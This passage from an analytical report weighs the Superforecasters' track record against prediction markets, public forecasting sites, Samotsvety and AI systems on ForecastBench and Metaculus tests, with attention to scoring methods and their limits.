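| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

The gains in these five races add up to 0.25, and the panel's lead across all 16 races was about 0.24, so the five account for the entire lead. Iowa alone accounts for more than a third of it. In each of the five, the panel gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won.

Election results in different states tend to differ from expectations in the same direction on the same night. The panel may have correctly judged that markets were underrating Democrats in 2026, which would be an achievement, but closer to one good judgement than to five. If all five Democrats had lost, the same forecasts would have scored clearly worse than Polymarket's.

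Comparing forecasts only on the eve of the vote also gives the panel little credit for moving before the market. In Kansas, the panel put the Democrat's chances at 52% on 26 October, when Polymarket had them at 38%. By 2 November, the market had almost caught up with the panel.

### Famous events and correct calls

Before the Brexit referendum of June 2016, Superforecasters gave Leave about a 23% chance. Betting markets also favoured Remain. Leave won, so the forecast scored 0.59 on the 0 to 1 Brier scale, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The miss worsens the panel's average score, but one result can't prove that 23% was the wrong probability.

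Presidential elections are just as hard to learn from. Fortune lists Donald Trump's victory in 2024 among the events that Kalshi "successfully predicted", and many people still hold his 2016 victory against the forecasters who favoured Hillary Clinton. If the correct probability is always 60%, a forecaster who always says 60% will outscore one who always says 50% in the long run, but only by an average of 0.01 per election. Chance shifts the difference in each election by about ten times as much, so it would take nearly 400 elections to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

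Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many analysts expected Russia to hold back because an invasion would obviously be costly, and they assumed that the Kremlin would weigh the costs as they did. Averaging many forecasts can't remove an assumption that most of the crowd shares. Clay Graubard, a forecaster who spoke to 80,000 Hours about the war, described drawing on predictions from Good Judgment, Metaculus and Hypermind. A fair comparison of these sites would have to match the date of each forecast, the deadline and the definition of an invasion, since a limited move into the Donbas might count on one site and not on another.

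The Economist offers a broader check by publishing Superforecasters' predictions in its annual preview of the coming year and later reporting how they turned out, so the company doesn't judge its own forecasts. For 2023 the magazine found that all eight forecasts were correct, including those on global and Chinese economic growth and on elections in Nigeria and Turkey. The panel has also missed some events, such as the emergence of the Omicron variant of Covid-19.

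"Eight out of eight" contains less information than a Brier score, though it sounds better, because it counts a forecast as correct whenever the outcome the forecaster rated most likely happened, whatever probability they gave it. A forecaster who gave each of the eight outcomes 60% would have a Brier score of 0.16, and one who gave each of them 95% would score 0.0025, yet both would have a perfect record. Like a raw Brier score, the count also doesn't account for how hard the questions were.

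A perfect count can be a sign of poor calibration. If the panel had given every favourite a 60% chance and those probabilities were right, all eight would have happened less than 2% of the time. At 90% the chance rises to 43%, and at 95% to 66%. Getting all eight right therefore suggests that the questions were fairly easy, the forecasts were too cautious, or the panel was lucky. The Economist could narrow down these explanations by scoring the probabilities it printed, ideally alongside market prices from the day it went to press.

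## Comparisons with public forecasters, Metaculus, Samotsvety and AI systems

The company's largest published study compares its panel with the users of GJ Open. Karvetski took the 108 questions that ran on both platforms over six years, on subjects from elections to Covid-19. He counted a day only if at least one person from each group forecast the same question that day, which left 16,358 days. He averaged each group's scores within each day and then across all the days, on the 0 to 2 scale:

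| | Superforecasters | GJ Open | Superforecasters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.166 | 0.259 | 35.9% |
| Aggregated forecasts | 0.146 | 0.195 | 25.1% |

The lead is smaller in the second row because aggregation cut the public's score by 25% and the Superforecasters' by only 12%. The public disagreed more, with a standard deviation among forecasts made on the same question and day of 10.2 percentage points on GJ Open, compared with 4.6 on the panel. At those spreads, a plain average would improve the public's score by roughly 0.02 and the Superforecasters' by 0.004. The actual improvements were 0.064 and 0.020, so much of the gain probably came from the company's own aggregation methods, which Karvetski applied to both groups but doesn't describe. The 25% lead in the second row is the more relevant figure for clients, because they buy the panel's combined forecast.

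The Superforecasters were also much better calibrated. Their probabilities differed from how often events happened by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for GJ Open users. The GJ Open users were overconfident, since events they gave a 0.4% chance on average happened 6.5% of the time. However, Karvetski calculated these figures from all 167,622 forecasts without matching them by day. Superforecasters made nearly 11 forecasts per question and GJ Open users made 2.8, so more of the Superforecasters' forecasts may have come late, when the answer was becoming clear.

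The timing result may matter more to clients. The Superforecasters were about as accurate 30 days before a question resolved as the public was on the day it resolved.

Karvetski also looked at the days when the public was completely wrong and scored 2.0. The Superforecasters averaged 1.22 on those days, equivalent to putting a 78% probability on the wrong outcome. Almost any group would look good compared with another group's worst days, and a score this poor suggests that the two groups tend to make the same mistakes.

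A professional panel should beat GJ Open, where the average user answered fewer than three of the 108 questions, against 25 for the average Superforecaster. The company also recruits from the site. Hatch says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that people must answer at least 100 questions there before the company will consider them for the panel, so the study partly compares people the company promoted with people it didn't. A harder test would be to pick GJ Open's best users on one set of questions and score them against the panel on another. As with the Polymarket test, the number of days exaggerates the amount of evidence, since each question supplied about 150 of them. Karvetski gives no margin of error.

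Still, elite teams probably do beat large crowds. Technicalities and colleagues thought this claim was sound, and an outside contest also supports it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022*, the average forecast of 12 superforecasters scored at the 97th percentile of 508 entrants. The average forecast of all 508 scored at the 84th, about the same as individual superforecasters. Entrants could spend no more than five minutes on each question, so the contest rewarded quick judgement rather than the long research and updating that the company sells.

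### The hybrid competition

The company's claim that it beat hybrid systems appears to come from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, an IARPA program that ended in May 2020. Research teams built platforms that gave volunteers machine-generated forecasts and then combined human and machine predictions. In one eight-month trial, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions. IARPA reports that the program improved accuracy by 10% over a human-only baseline.

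No scored comparison between the 100 Superforecasters and these systems appears to be public, but the claim is plausible. If the panel beats an ordinary crowd by 25%, as on GJ Open, and a hybrid system beats an ordinary crowd by 10%, the panel should beat the hybrid by about 17%. This estimate is rough because the crowds and questions differed. The machines were also much weaker than today's, so beating them is little evidence of how the panel would compare with current AI systems.

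### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public forecasting site that pays a group of experts, called Pro Forecasters. In October 2022, Metaculus (2022) announced that the Pros and Good Judgment's panel would answer the same ten questions about technology, global development and social progress, looking one to 100 years ahead. This is the closest the two groups have come to a contest. Good Judgment chose the questions, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, and at least ten Pros answered each. The two organizations said they would compare results, but they appear not to have published a scored comparison, although the answers for 2023 should be long known. Ten questions would be too few to rank the two groups anyway.

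The published scores of Metaculus and the Superforecasters don't show which is more accurate, because the two sites asked different questions. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for its main aggregate on questions that resolved in 2021. Karvetski's figure for the Superforecasters' aggregate is 0.146, or 0.073 on the 0 to 1 scale that Metaculus uses, which is 32% lower, and so better. A small difference in difficulty could produce the whole gap. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would average about 0.107 on events with an 88% chance of happening and about 0.073 on events with a 92% chance.

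Hatch writes that Metaculus Pros are good forecasters but "are not Good Judgment Superforecasters", because superforecasting is a specific, team-based process. However, the two organizations select people in similar ways. Pros must have scored in the top 2% on Metaculus, the same cutoff that GJP used, and have at least 75 resolved questions and a year's experience. Hatch's distinction is a good reason not to credit one group with the other's results, but it isn't evidence of which group is better.

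### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that became known through CSET-Foretell, a tournament started by a Georgetown University research center and later renamed INFER. Three members, Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, competed as a team and won in 2020 and 2021. Samotsvety reports the team's relative scores, which measure accuracy against other forecasters, with lower scores being better. In 2020 the team scored −0.912 and the runner-up −0.062. In 2021 the team scored −3.259, the runner-up −0.889 and a group of "Pro Forecasters" −0.267.

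The 2021 figures must be totals over many questions, because Brier scores only go up to 2, so one average couldn't be 3.259 better than another. A team can build up a larger total by answering more questions, so a figure 3.7 times the runner-up's doesn't mean the team was 3.7 times as accurate. Winning two seasons in a row is better evidence of skill than that ratio.

Samotsvety and the company's panel also overlap. Eight of the 16 members on the group's website are Superforecasters, though none of the three tournament winners is. Twelve members list their GJ Open scores beside the median for the questions they answered. On average, the eight Superforecasters' scores are 27% lower (better) than the median, and the other four members' are also about 27% lower. The members answered different questions, so this isn't a proper test, but it gives no sign that the group's Superforecasters are better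 than their colleagues.

One of the three winners has argued in an online forum that Samotsvety is better than the Superforecasters. His main evidence was that he and his two teammates had each done much better on INFER than at least a few superforecasters who took part. He also pointed to two Superforecaster forecasts he had criticized. A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, he wrote, Superforecasters gave an 84% chance of no invasion, while he gave 55%. During the Delta wave of Covid-19, when average daily cases peaked at about 150,000, they gave a 14% chance that the average would exceed 140,000 and a 2% chance that it would exceed 210,000.

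Another forum user replied that anyone who looks only at cases where a group was wrong will find some, even if the group is excellent. This is a strong objection. On Ukraine, the Samotsvety member also thought an invasion less likely than not, and he acknowledged that Metaculus was close to the Superforecasters. On Covid-19, he criticized the 2% as too low, but cases never reached that threshold. He accepted that a list of questions chosen in advance would be a better test, but said this was hard to arrange because most of the company's forecasts are private. A superforecaster in the discussion offered a different explanation, that panel members have little incentive to research every question deeply.

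Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* also ranks Samotsvety above ordinary superforecasters, but largely based on the group's own track record page, which it calls "something of an advertisement". The Samotsvety member said he would welcome a tournament against the Superforecasters, but none appears to have taken place.

### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

The company's rivals now include AI systems, and the main evidence about them comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Tetlock co-wrote the paper that introduced it, so the benchmark has no obvious bias against superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them ("dataset questions") from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half ("market questions") come from prediction markets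 and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus, and participants see the market's price.

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered new questions ever since, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the method using the institute's public code and data. For each market question, the benchmark subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's own squared error. It then converts the average difference, A, into an index on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50:

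Index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

where C is the market's average squared error on all the market questions that have resolved. On the 57 that had resolved from their round, the superforecasters had an average error of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so A is −0.0173. With C at 0.0769 in August 2026, their index was 75.6.

This treats a given margin over the market in 2024 as equal to the same margin in 2026. Dominus corrected for the possibility that the superforecasters had happened to get questions on which markets are easier to beat, and their score barely changed. This correction doesn't account for any improvement in the markets over time. Prediction markets have grown enormously since 2024, and if their prices are now more accurate, the superforecasters' margin was easier to achieve then than it would be in 2026.

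### From a clear lead to likely parity

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many superforecasters expected an early AI win because of the benchmark's design and didn't think such a win would mean much.

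Good Judgment made a fuller defense in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Four Google DeepMind models had recently ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The company pointed out that this leaderboard covered only dataset questions and that three of the four models had already dropped back. On market questions, which it considered closer to its clients' concerns, superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. It converted these scores to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and described the AI's error as about 50% larger, which is the same as saying the superforecasters' error was about 34% smaller.

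That lead lasted less than three months. According to Dominus, an AI system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was ahead on those questions, and that the overall accuracy of systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system searches for recent news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. According to Metaculus, the institute had projected the previous October that AI would reach parity in November 2026.

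By August, Cassi led the superforecasters on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' index had fallen from 80.3, even though none of their forecasts had changed, because C had risen by 37% as more questions resolved. Cassi would still have led without this change of scale, by about 81.5 to 80.3 using April's value of C.

### The company's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* called the finding "clickbait" and compared the superforecasters to runners who had left the track two years earlier. It is right to object to the old baseline, and the institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Hatch adds that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions. ForecastBench therefore fails two of the four checks for a fair comparison, the ones on questions and dates.

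The company also says the superforecasters worked largely alone, under time pressure, on a large batch of questions, which could easily matter. GJP credited teams and markets with an improvement of about 10%. If teamwork had cut the superforecasters' error on market questions by that much, their index in August would have been 77.3 and they would still have led Cassi. But with 57 questions, neither that lead nor Cassi's actual lead would mean much.

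Its objection about the number of forecasters is weaker. About eight superforecasters answered each question, while a basic client project has 16 or more. Doubling the size of a group halves the part of its error that comes from individual disagreement. Given the spread Karvetski measured on the panel, going from eight people to 16 would reduce the squared error by about 0.0001, compared with Cassi's August lead of about 0.005. Even if people working alone disagreed twice as much, the gain would be only about a tenth of that lead.

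Human forecasters and AI systems each make just one forecast per market question, and neither can update it. ForecastBench therefore doesn't measure updating, which Superforecasters do well and clients pay for, but this doesn't put them at a disadvantage on the questions it includes. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is biased against AI systems because it compares a single AI forecast with the median of a crowd. That complaint doesn't apply to Cassi, which combines several models.

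The company suspects that leading AI systems may simply copy market prices. One older model, GPT-4.5, did almost that. But the superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Dominus calculated that copying the price shown to participants would earn an index of 70.9, and copying the newer price from the day forecasts were due would earn 72.3. Cassi scored 76.6, well above both, so copying can't explain its result. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price shown to them.

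The company's argument about the questions is stronger. It says that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are effectively dataset questions. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so they were already nearly settled. Success on such questions may not predict success on a client's question about a coup or a new sanctions regime.

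### Tests on the same questions

The Financial Times compared the company's panel, the market and an AI system on Fed decisions since November 2024, according to *Not So Fast*. The newspaper ran the AI on past decisions and tried to keep it from using later information. The AI only matched the market, and it relied heavily on market prices. In September 2025 the Superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The comparison favors the panel, but it covers only one AI system and about a dozen decisions, all on the panel's best subject.

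Metaculus has a broader test, though its human side consists of Pros rather than Superforecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how ten Pros and 173 bots forecast 99 of the same questions in early 2026. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using other questions, then combined each side's forecasts by the same method. It scored each question as

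100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

using the probabilities that the two sides had given to the actual outcome. The bots averaged −1.25, which is roughly the difference between giving the right outcome 79% and giving it 80%. The gap wasn't statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had averaged −20, more like 65% against 80%. Individual Pros still did well, and nine of the ten beat every bot.

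Good Judgment Inc's *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus's earlier finding that Pros led the bots "by a large margin", but most of that margin was gone by the spring 2026 round. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the best people and the best bots too close to tell apart, based on another Metaculus tournament in which people took the first two places and a bot came third.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. Good Judgment doubts that the new round will settle the argument if the design stays the same. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for all entrants, and says none has accepted.

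### Predicting AI progress

Hatch says people will keep an advantage over machines where data are sparse and conditions are changing. The progress of AI itself is a subject of that kind, and superforecasters have done badly on it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast risks to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had resolved, including four on AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

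| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four errors are related, because anyone who expected slow progress would have made all of them.

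Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution helped them elsewhere. They expected direct air capture of carbon dioxide to reach 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, while experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

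The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
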